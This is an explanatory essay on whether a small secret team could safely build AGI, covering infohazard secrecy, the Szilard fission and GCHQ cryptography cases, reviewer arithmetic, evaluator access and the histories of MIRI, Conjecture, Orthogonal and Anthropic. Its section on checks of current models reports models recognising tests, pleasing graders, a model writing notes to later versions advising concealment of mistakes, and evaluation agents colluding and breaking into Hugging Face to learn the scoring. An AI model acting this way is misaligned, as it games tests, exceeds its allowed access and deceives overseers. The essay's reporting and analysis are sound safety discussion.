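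Social status makes the problem worse. Someone who claims to have a dangerous idea looks brilliant and responsible, and nobody can show otherwise without seeing the idea. Inside an organisation, access to secrets becomes a sign of rank, and leaders can justify a decision with reasons they call too dangerous to share. Millidge mostly blames ordinary social pressures for this, but warns that a dishonest leader could use the same secrecy rules to isolate employees and stop them from telling each other about bad behaviour.

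A group of trusted reviewers is the usual remedy. Millidge expects such a group to get more requests than it can handle, and thinks most insights needed for alignment will come from people outside it. He points to Albert Einstein, who was a patent clerk when he made his early discoveries and couldn't have made them if professors at a few elite universities had kept theoretical physics to themselves.

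Millidge would call an idea hazardous only with strong experimental evidence that it substantially improves capabilities and works on real systems at scale. The idea must also be new to the field and have no particular value for safety. He would still keep quiet about a trick that made training 100 times faster.

Byrnes objected that requiring an idea to work at scale would let some of the most dangerous ideas through. He expects AGI to need a new approach, and compares today's models to aeroplanes and AGI to a rocket that nobody has built yet. The rocket won't fly until someone invents its fuel, and inventing that fuel won't improve any aeroplane. He also thinks it matters who is speaking. Hardly anyone will listen if an unknown person names the right approach to AGI, but a leading researcher who names it in a keynote lecture might redirect the field.

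Byrnes would ask whether capabilities researchers are likely to find and publish the idea anyway before AGI arrives. If they are, a safety researcher can often keep it private and work on something else until they publish it. This also wastes little effort if the idea is wrong. But delaying publication does more harm when timelines are short.

His question also helps most when the decision matters least. If others are about to find an idea, neither publishing nor withholding it does much harm. If nobody else is close, publishing could speed up AGI by much more, but alignment researchers may have no other way of getting the idea in time. Byrnes acknowledges that Millidge worked closer to mainstream capabilities research than he does, which may explain part of their disagreement. Someone improving current models can test an idea within weeks, while someone working on theories of the brain may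 never get a clear result.

### Fission, 1939–1940

The best-known attempt by scientists to keep a dangerous idea secret came just before the Second World War. Its success depended on how many groups had to stay silent, how soon someone else would discover the idea, and whether those who knew it could use it alone.

The physicist Leo Szilard had been thinking since 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each split atom releases particles that split more atoms. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) recounts what he did after learning in January 1939 that uranium atoms can split. Whether a chain reaction was possible depended on how many neutrons each split released, and Szilard wanted to keep the answer from Germany. He approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied, "Nuts!" They disagreed about what was prudent. Fermi thought a chain reaction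 unlikely and wanted to play the possibility down, while Szilard wanted to assume the worst.

On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that scientists might have to withhold such results, and that he would send a cable if they agreed to. Two days later, Fermi wrote to Joliot about other matters and said he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

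Fermi and Szilard had by then found the same thing. German troops entered what was left of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, and a few days later Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay Columbia's papers. He saw no point in keeping them back once he had read the French article, but Szilard argued that the *number* of neutrons, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible, was still secret. Szilard and his friends proposed that physicists send their papers to journals as usual, to prove who had been first, but that the journals wait to print them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

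| Asked to keep quiet in spring 1939 | Response |
|---|---|
| Fermi, Columbia | Opposed secrecy but agreed to accept the majority's decision |
| Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, Britain | Promised support |
| Niels Bohr, Copenhagen | Doubted that it would work but went along |
| Richard Roberts's group, Washington | Promised to withhold future papers |
| Joliot's group, Paris | Published |

Joliot believed in open science, and his team also feared losing credit and the money to develop nuclear power. They doubted that everyone would keep to an agreement not to publish when, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were promoting it. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them. They had also read an incorrect American press report that Roberts's group had already made the same discovery. Szilard explained that Roberts had seen a different,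 harmless effect, but Joliot cabled back that he would publish.

On 22 April, *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Germany wrote to the War Office and the education ministry, and George Thomson warned the British government. Both countries began official research programmes.

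In March 1939, only Paris and Columbia were doing this kind of experiment, so the two groups could have kept the first result secret. The French believed they had many more competitors, and Fermi's letter had encouraged this. A team that overestimates its competition will publish too readily, since it expects to gain nothing from silence. Even a perfect agreement might not have lasted long, because the two laboratories made the discovery within weeks of each other.

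### The graphite measurement

Szilard had more success the following year. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, seemed the only practical choice, and in spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that it absorbs very few neutrons. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, the senior physicist who had given up on secrecy the year before, then made the same request, and Fermi kept the figure private.

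German scientists made their own measurement later in 1940 and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water but never obtained enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But later historians, among them Mark Walker, point out that some German scientists suspected impurities in the graphite, and that army officials considered purer graphite too expensive when heavy water seemed likely to work. If so, Fermi's figure might have made less difference.

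In 2015, MIRI published a case study of Szilard by Katja Grace, noting that nobody had separately vetted its conclusions. Grace judged that his secrecy efforts probably slowed the German nuclear project, but that this may not have mattered much because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

The secret survived partly because the Germans made a mistake. They asked the right question within months, and a better experiment would have answered it. Keeping a measurement secret works only until a rival repeats it correctly, and nobody at Columbia could have counted on the Germans getting it wrong.

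The physicists at Columbia also couldn't build a reactor by themselves. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account published in 1945, records that a government committee recommended buying four tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide for the carbon measurements. The Army and Navy's first contribution was $6,000. But Szilard's secret was useful before his side could build a reactor, because its first purpose was to keep Germany from building one. The American government could use the measurements later.

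Physicists outside Columbia still published freely. In June 1940, two scientists at Berkeley described the first step towards making plutonium, without realising how it related to bombs. Their article caused so many protests that the physicist Gregory Breit was able to organise a voluntary system in which journal editors sent papers on fission to a committee. The committee circulated sensitive papers privately and promised to publish them eventually with their original dates. Within a few weeks, it had stopped American publication of sensitive fission research, without any government involvement. Breit had an advantage that AI researchers lack, because nearly all important American physics papers passed through one journal, whereas anyone can now put an AI paper online in an afternoon.

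### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

A single organisation can keep a secret far more easily than a group of rival laboratories, but it can't stop others from having the same idea. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, kept its discovery of public-key cryptography secret, but outsiders discovered it too. In public-key cryptography, anyone can lock a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient has the private key that unlocks it, so the two sides don't have to share a secret key in advance as they would with an ordinary code.

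James Ellis of GCHQ showed in 1970 that this was possible in principle, but couldn't find a practical method. Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined the agency, found one in 1973. His method works because multiplying two large prime numbers is much easier than recovering them from the product. A computer can multiply 61 by 53 in one step, but someone who knows only the product, 3,233, has to search for the factors, and with numbers hundreds of digits long the search becomes impractical. Malcolm Williamson then found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. Researchers outside the agency soon found all three ideas independently.

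| Idea | At GCHQ | In public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure messages without a shared secret key | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About 6 years |
| A practical method using prime numbers | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | About 4 years |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About 2 years |

GCHQ shared the work with its American counterpart, the National Security Agency, and staff at both agencies were legally required to keep it secret. GCHQ didn't reveal that it had been first until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. By then the idea had been public for 21 years, so GCHQ had long been protecting only the history of the discovery.

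The agency also made little use of its lead. The method needed expensive computers, and as far as outsiders know, GCHQ never put it into service in those years. A government has less need for it because it can send keys to its embassies by courier. Public-key cryptography is most valuable to strangers, such as a customer and an online shop, who could benefit only after someone had published it.

A small team with a new alignment method and no frontier model would be much like GCHQ. Even if the method stays secret, it can't make any system safer until a company that trains frontier models uses it. A way of training stronger models is more like the graphite measurement, because a careful team may benefit just from a reckless developer not having it. But the team would still need its rivals to overlook the method or test it badly, as the Germans did with carbon, while thousands of researchers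 and their AI agents are looking for this kind of improvement.

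## How a small team could know its system is safe

A team that keeps its secrets and finishes first still has to decide whether to use its system. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai argues that a small team working quickly and in private can't gain enough justified confidence to do so. Even if alignment is easy and the team has made no mistakes, it has no reliable way of knowing that. A cautious team would therefore never launch, which makes the project pointless, and a team that launched anyway would be reckless even if nothing went wrong.

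Dai wanted an argument that would still hold if alignment were technically easy, because he thinks opponents of building AGI have relied too much on the claim that alignment is hard.

### Problems that nobody is looking for

His argument rests on illegible safety problems. Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* defines a legible problem as one that company leaders and policymakers can recognise and understand. They are unlikely to allow deployment while such a problem looks unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may well deploy the system without solving it. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the problem is legible. But people might never notice a problem with an AI adviser that is excellent at science but bad at philosophy, and slowly talks them into a mistaken idea of what is worth wanting.

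Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* includes people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good. A team that sets out to save the world is especially prone to this, and its members can't easily point out to each other a tendency they all share.

This distinction leads Dai to think that safety research on very legible problems can have little value or even do harm. Suppose a company won't release a model until someone fixes five visible faults. A team that fixes them brings the release forward, so a sixth fault that nobody noticed reaches the public sooner.

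One reader objected that leaders might not stop for a legible problem either, because competition could push them to deploy a system with a known 20% chance of catastrophe. In at least one recent case they did stop. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. But this fault was about as legible as a fault can be, because it showed up in the company's own tests.

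### What an expert can know

Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* describes Dai as a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, and he takes his main comparison from that field. A security proof typically shows that anyone who broke a scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be very hard. The proof holds only if its assumptions do. It may assume, for instance, that an attacker sees only encrypted messages, when a real attacker can also time how long decryption takes. Schemes whose proofs had passed public review have failed because of such assumptions years after they went into wide use.

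Before trusting an alignment method, Dai would want thousands of world-class researchers to examine it over years or decades, under rules designed to offset human bias. His model is academic cryptography and the open process that NIST, the American standards agency, uses to choose encryption standards. A team that depends on speed and secrecy can't get this kind of review.

A commenter replied that, applied to cryptography, this argument would wrongly imply that nobody can know a code is secure. Plenty of people trust codes they invented themselves, but an expert can still know that a system is secure against a stated class of attacks, as long as certain mathematical conjectures are true. That is correct, but alignment researchers can't yet state such limits. They have no agreed list of the ways a system might fail, and any list they wrote would leave out the illegible problems.

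Daniel Kokotajlo draws a similar contrast with rockets in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, April 2025). SpaceX could base its Starship simulations on well-understood physics and decades of measurements, and its test rockets still kept blowing up. Nobody has laws of cognition that predict which goals a large network will acquire in training, or a reliable way to measure those goals afterwards.

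A team that wanted to build a sovereign would have to be right about philosophy too. Cryptographers warn amateurs not to "roll their own" encryption, and Dai accuses MIRI of rolling its own metaethics, its theory of what moral claims are and what could make them true. He once asked Yudkowsky how anyone would catch his mistakes if he was the only philosopher on the team. One commenter wondered why academic philosophers' approval should count for much if bad incentives have broken their field, but admitted that you can know everyone else is wrong without knowing that you are right.

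Another reply to Dai was that a team can try to solve alignment and build nothing if it fails. Oliver Habryka credits MIRI with doing roughly this when it dropped its private research. But MIRI was giving up on research that hadn't worked. Stopping would be much harder with a finished system and a rival one month behind, and hardest if the design seemed almost right. Dai thinks we were lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas were far from right, because if they had nearly worked, MIRI itself would have had a high chance of destroying the world.

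### How much more reviewers add

Steven Byrnes answered Dai that a larger and more democratic project would ignore the same illegible problems. Whether he is right depends on how hard a flaw is to see. If each reviewer independently finds a given flaw with probability q, then n reviewers all miss it with probability

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If one expert in 20 would notice a flaw (q = 5%), five reviewers miss it 77% of the time and 50 reviewers miss it 8% of the time, so a large review helps a great deal. But adding reviewers achieves almost nothing if q is practically zero for everyone, as Byrnes fears.

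The formula also assumes that reviewers miss flaws independently of one another. If there is a 30% chance that they share an assumption that hides the flaw, the chance that they all miss it is 0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Reviewers, each with q = 5% | Flaw missed if reviewers are independent | Flaw missed with a 30% chance of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 84% |
| 20 | 36% | 55% |
| 50 | 8% | 35% |
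| 1,000 | almost never | 30% |

When reviewers share a blind spot, the last 950 in the table add almost nothing. A group of 50 does better if it draws on five schools of thought. If each school has an independent 30% chance of a blind spot, the group misses the flaw only 19% of the time. A small team that asks its friends to check its work gets few reviewers, and most of them think alike.

Suppose a team initially puts the chance of a fatal flaw in its system at 50%. Based on these figures, that chance falls only to 44% if five independent reviewers find nothing, and to 7% if 50 find nothing. If the 50 reviewers may share a blind spot, it falls only to 26%.

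A team that puts the danger from its rivals at 90% would launch in all three cases. The argument in the thread ended close to this point. Dai's main critic thought the two of them agreed that builders should meet a very high bar and that nobody knows how to meet it, but disagreed about how high it should be "in desperate straits". Lowering the bar is a problem because the 90% is also the team's own estimate. Dai warned of a bias towards seeing oneself as careful and others as reckless, which leads a team to underestimate the danger from its own system and overestimate the danger from its rivals, and both errors favour launching.

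### What checks on current models have found

Companies already struggle to check systems much weaker than one that could perform a pivotal act. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very hard to learn much from a test about how a model will behave in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that test results are less accurate for groups of agents than for single models.

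A clean test result is weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise tests, because it may behave differently in them. Apollo Research and OpenAI found this behaviour, called evaluation awareness, in joint work, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Suppose an unsafe model misbehaves in 60% of the tests it doesn't recognise, and a safe model never misbehaves. If the unsafe model recognises no tests, a team that starts with even odds can lower its estimate that the model is unsafe to 29% after one clean result. If the unsafe model recognises four tests in five and behaves well in those, the same result lowers the estimate only to 47%.

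Training can also teach a model to please whoever grades it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured graders' preferences over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders as reinforcement learning went on. UA.News reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, had started writing notes to later versions of itself that recommended concealing mistakes and unsafe conduct from users. Developers hope to catch such behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. Apollo is now studying at OpenAI, among other questions, whether that reasoning would reveal an attempt to undermine safeguards.

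In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how the evaluation was scored. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model just before release couldn't have caught this, because it arose much earlier in development.

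The outside investigators gave the public an account of the agents' behaviour that didn't come from OpenAI alone. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes the severe limits of their work. Three people had six days on site over three visits. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. He also admitted that researchers lack good ways to oversee many AIs working together.

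A team of twelve would have the same difficulty with its own records. If its members divided 70,000 messages from a single incident between them and spent a minute on each, they would need about two and a half working weeks. They could give the job to AI agents, but 50 copies of one model share most of their blind spots, so they are closer to one reviewer than to 50 independent ones.

Testing also has risks. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had found cases in which its models went beyond a test's intended boundaries. A small team that sent its system to an outside tester would have to trust the tester's containment as well as its own.

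### Whether secrecy is wrong as well as unsafe

Kokotajlo expects a company to hide its first AGI for some months, because it will fear a public backlash and faster-moving rivals. Only a few dozen people would be responsible for finding out whether the system is trustworthy, and an equally small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. He recalls that some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They did some calculations, argued about it and concluded that the test was safe. He expects similar arguments about AGI, with fewer calculations and more speculation, and thinks the most likely result is a misaligned system that the people in charge believe to be aligned.

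One of the failures he lists would be very hard for a system's creators to notice. The system might do exactly what they wished and also reflect their vanity, selfishness or carelessness about risk. They could test it for years and approve of everything it did.

If the system works, the same few people could use it to take power over everyone else. Kokotajlo used to think the best protection was for good people to reach AGI first, but he now expects even they would be tempted to abuse it. For example, they might fear a trial for reckless decisions they made along the way and ask their AI how to avoid one. In the interview *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, he estimates that about ten minds could end up deciding almost everything, because a handful of companies would each run millions of copies of one to three models.

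Kokotajlo also once believed that openness would make the race worse. He changed his mind because he thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can regardless, and because secrecy tends to keep out the public better than it keeps out spies. The Soviet Union, for example, learned about the Manhattan Project while it was still secret from Congress. Security experts at the leading AI companies tell him that China has probably already penetrated the companies' systems.

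Kokotajlo's argument is mainly about large companies that keep the White House informed. It applies more strongly to a private team of twelve, which would have fewer people to object and no elected official involved. However, a commenter on *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* doubts that anyone could get so far ahead in secret, because that would take a sudden jump instead of a steady acceleration, and strong competition makes an isolated breakthrough less likely. If progress is gradual, the public will have more warning than Kokotajlo fears.

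The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* requires "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in" before anyone builds a superintelligence. A secret team fails the second condition even if its system is safe, since people can't agree to something they have never heard of. Dai thinks a plan based on speed and secrecy can't meet this standard. He was surprised that his main critic in the thread, who would plausibly tell a team with a real solution to go ahead, had signed the statement.

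Byrnes accepts that an international project, like a CERN for AI, would have a better claim to legitimacy, but he doesn't expect it to produce a better outcome. This is a serious answer if a race is unavoidable and only the outcome matters. It won't satisfy people who think that those who bear a risk have a right to refuse it. A public process can also decide against building the system at all, which extra reviewers can't do.

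### Letting outsiders check without publishing

Kokotajlo proposes that companies keep their weights private but publish what their internal models can do, along with a safety case (a written argument for why a system won't cause a disaster), and let employees criticise it publicly. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get closely monitored access to every model the company uses internally. He estimates that this would put ten to a thousand times as much brainpower into checking for misalignment. A small team could offer such access without explaining how it trained its model, although rivals would learn that its approach works.

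Embedded evaluators are a more private option. They work inside a company and can see much of what its staff see. Outside evaluators saw far less in earlier tests. METR's staff explained in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that they should not be described as having "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because they lacked the necessary access, had signed nondisclosure agreements and had no formal role in the decision to deploy.

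In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised them "employee-like access". Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture does, and a damaging finding could cost it money. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would fund their own work.

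OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI selects the staff it may talk to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
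| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Some of the terms are good. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's two reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

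Even so, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, concludes that the access is nothing like an employee's and notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

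Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three people who had worked on safety, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. Whoever is right, employees who saw this happen have a reason not to volunteer information.

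A dozen people with a secret method could offer better terms than these, but, as with Conjecture's outside reviewers, each person they admit could leak it. If each person has a 99% chance of keeping quiet, the method has an 89% chance of staying secret among the original dozen. Adding six evaluators, as many as Apollo is sending to OpenAI, lowers that to 83%. Adding 50 instead lowers it to 54%.

Six independent evaluators who each have a 5% chance of finding a flaw would all miss it 74% of the time. Each should have a better chance if they can read all the code, question anyone and follow the whole training run. If this access raises that chance to 30%, the six would miss the flaw only 12% of the time, nearly as good as 50 independent evaluators at 5%. A small team that wants to stay secret therefore has to hide almost nothing from the few outsiders it admits. It should choose evaluators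 who disagree with its approach, since they are less likely to share its blind spots, and have someone else pay them. Yudkowsky's "trustworthy command" would also have to include them in the decision to launch, because a team that can overrule its evaluators is still relying on its own judgment.

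## What became of the teams that tried

Anthropic is the only one of the five best-known teams in this debate that has publicly built a frontier system and had to decide whether to launch it. The other four are MIRI, Conjecture, Orthogonal and Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI).

### MIRI

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. They wanted to build AI smarter than humans as fast as possible, because they assumed a more intelligent mind would be more moral. Yudkowsky soon decided this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what people now call alignment. That year it also cancelled Flare, a programming language it had been developing, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

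For several years the institute mostly tried to interest other people in the problem. It ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012, then sold it and took the name MIRI. From 2013, its main work was Agent Foundations, a published research programme meant to help the new field of alignment as well as MIRI. A real AI is part of the world it reasons about, and might copy itself or damage its own hardware. Textbook decision theory treats an agent as separate from that world, so MIRI's researchers looked for a theory that covers such cases.

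MIRI's private research programme, which began in 2017, was closer to an attempt to build AI. Developers train today's neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numbers a little at a time to reduce its errors. MIRI's researchers wanted a practical alternative that people could understand and align. They were trying to invent the foundations for an AGI but left open who would eventually build it.

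MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) urged software engineers to join this work. MIRI's spending rose from roughly $1.9 million in 2017 to $7.7 million in 2020, when the team was at its largest. As of its December update, more than two-thirds of the money MIRI had received in 2020 came from one foundation, Open Philanthropy.

In late 2019, MIRI still felt it was making "steady progress", though the concrete results had disappointed it. A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He gave three possible reasons without choosing between them: MIRI may have done the work badly, the problem may be too hard, or the theory behind the project may be wrong. Progress had also been too slow for the time he thought remained. Some researchers left, and others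 tried to rescue the project.

A new team's best course depends on which of Soares's explanations is right. If MIRI carried out a good idea badly, someone should try it again. If the problem is too hard, the next team needs more time or better people. If the theory is wrong, nobody should repeat the project. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because the notes and experiments are still private. MIRI's secrecy may have kept a dangerous idea from spreading, but it also keeps later teams from learning what went wrong.

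MIRI did publish other theoretical work in 2020, but warned that its public papers weren't representative of its research. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when none of your hypotheses is exactly right. For example, a weather forecaster faces this problem after a volcanic eruption if none of their models include volcanoes. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames gave researchers a way to describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings.

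Under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee gave the personal view that Agent Foundations had clearly been worthwhile, because its ideas had become basic to how people discuss agency in AI. The employee also called an ambitious "research push of 2020/2021" the right bet, but said it had produced essentially nothing. The employee is not an impartial judge, but had no obvious reason to exaggerate the failure. On this account, MIRI did better when it published theory for others than when it worked privately toward building something.

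After two years of looking for a better plan, MIRI changed its strategy in 2023. Its leaders had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time. GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected, and they were surprised by how seriously the public and politicians took warnings about extinction. MIRI decided to put policy and communications ahead of research and to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. The announcement, in January 2024, included a dissent from one colleague, who argued that research was still what MIRI could do better than others.

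MIRI now has communications and governance teams and does a small amount of technical research. Its governance researchers have drafted an international agreement to stop the AI race, and Yudkowsky and Soares's book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. In 2025, MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million, nearly as much as in its largest year of research (MIRI, 2025).

A lack of money didn't stop MIRI from trying to build again. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that it raised $3.4 million in December 2025, against a target of $6 million, and then received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. These gifts roughly tripled its reserves. They would pay for only a small part of a frontier training run, but they could have funded another private research programme for two years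 at its 2020 rate of spending.

### Conjecture

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in late 2021, and it opened in London a few months later. Leahy said in 2022 that no other alignment organisation was fully committed to acting as if AGI might be five years away. He thought a 30% chance of such a short timeline was enough to justify acting that way. He was confident that humanity could solve alignment if it had a hundred years, but mostly agreed with Yudkowsky that it wouldn't do so in time.

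Conjecture planned to pay for alignment research by selling products. Leahy believed that existing language models made many profitable products possible, and that the company could therefore earn money without pushing AI capabilities further. The money would support many research teams with different ideas, in the hope that one of the ideas would work.

Conjecture raised about $10 million in 2022, mainly from venture capitalists, and grew from four employees to at least 22 by 2023. By one outside estimate, a third of them worked on products, including a transcription tool called Verbalize. If each employee cost $200,000 a year, $10 million would employ 22 people for a little over two years, less than half the five years Leahy was planning for. The company therefore needed revenue or new investors well before it could expect to finish its research.

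Conjecture's first research agenda lasted about eight months. Its researchers studied the insides of neural networks and developed "simulator theory", the idea that a language model is better understood as an imitator of many characters than as a single agent with its own goals. In November 2022, the company turned to cognitive emulation, which Singh describes as an architecture that limits an AI's capabilities and makes it reason in ways people can understand and control. If asked to design a bridge, such a system would work through steps an engineer could check.

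Cognitive emulation resembles the minimal aligned AGI because both limit what the system can do to make it safer. Conjecture gave up many of its other approaches to pursue it, and many of its interpretability researchers left after the change. The incubator it had set up to produce independent researchers doesn't seem to have met its goals.

In 2023, outside critics published a long review of Conjecture after showing the company a draft. They thought that even its combined research wouldn't meet the standard of a workshop paper, which is shorter and needs less originality than a full conference paper. They also thought Conjecture had hired too fast, before it had promising results, and had no clear plan for handling conflicts between profit and safety. They advised most people to work elsewhere.

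The critics were also sceptical of cognitive emulation, but they couldn't assess it properly because Conjecture withheld details under its policy on information hazards. They suggested that Conjecture show the plan to a few trusted researchers. They also pointed out that only Leahy had access to every secret project, so other employees might not be able to tell whether the company was making AI more dangerous.

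Conjecture accepted some of this criticism. It had already acknowledged that its researchers were inexperienced and that it had put too much work into its post on simulators, which experienced researchers hadn't found useful. But it thought it had spent too long making its work polished and readable, while the critics found many of the posts hard to understand. It also told the critics that it was much more excited about cognitive emulation than about the work they had examined in most detail.

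The critics' standard may be too strict for a company that expects most of its ideas to fail. But such a company needs to recognise the few that work, and Conjecture made this harder by keeping its most important plan from people who could have tested it. In October 2026, Singh still listed Conjecture as an alignment start-up that had investigated cognitive emulation. Conjecture has not publicly shown a system that delivers what the approach promised, and the five years from Leahy's 2022 interview end in 2027.

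### Orthogonal

Tamsin Leake co-founded Orthogonal, a nonprofit with a handful of researchers, in 2023. She also expected AGI soon, but her approach was much closer to the old Friendly AI plan than to Conjecture's. Orthogonal wanted to write down a goal in mathematics that would have good results even if a superintelligence pursued it as hard as it could.

Its main proposal was the "question-answer counterfactual interval", or QACI. Suppose a researcher finds a file containing a question on her computer, thinks about it for a week and saves her answer in another file. QACI is a formula that describes what she would have saved if the first file had contained a different question. Feeding her answers into new questions lets the formula describe a very long chain of thought by many imaginary versions of her. The AI's goal would be whatever they finally decided it should be, so nobody would have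 to define a good future in advance.

Today's researchers would not have to settle the hardest questions of ethics under this approach, but it has serious problems. The formula has to pick out one file on one computer from a mathematical description of the whole universe, and no computer could calculate the result exactly. The intended answer to the second problem is that the AI only needs a good guess, just as a person can sensibly guess what a friend would say without simulating the friend's brain.

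Nobody knows how to make a neural network pursue a formula, and this is the harder problem for a small team with short timelines. Developers today reward a network for its behaviour and hope that it acquires the right goals. Even a perfect version of QACI would therefore need a different kind of AI, or a breakthrough in training, before anyone could use it. Orthogonal has announced neither, but Leake thinks almost any idea about AI may be dangerous to share, so it is hard to know how much progress there has been.

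### Anthropic

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), they were concerned that OpenAI wasn't on a path to develop AI safely. They quickly raised hundreds of millions of dollars and released the chatbot Claude in early 2023.

Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be among the leaders. It also thinks safety researchers need access to the strongest models, because some problems appear only in those models. This is the argument for direct construction, except that it doesn't call for a small team or a single decisive system.

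The company managed to stay near the frontier, but it is no longer small. Investors valued it at around $20 billion in 2024 and at about $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026. Its revenue for the first half of that year was $16.3 billion, which WGCU reports was 1,300% more than a year earlier. The public offering and a private share sale together raised more than $107 billion, over 13 times what SSI has raised in total.

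Anthropic needs so much money because it has committed to spend about $900 billion on computing power and data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. At the rate of the first half of 2026, its entire revenue would take nearly 28 years to cover that sum. Revenue is growing far too fast for it to actually take that long, but the company needs much of that growth to continue. A long pause would risk leaving it unable to pay for the computers it has ordered.

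Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate for its models. A new version without that promise took effect on 24 February 2026, nine months before Anthropic went public. Semafor reported that February, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

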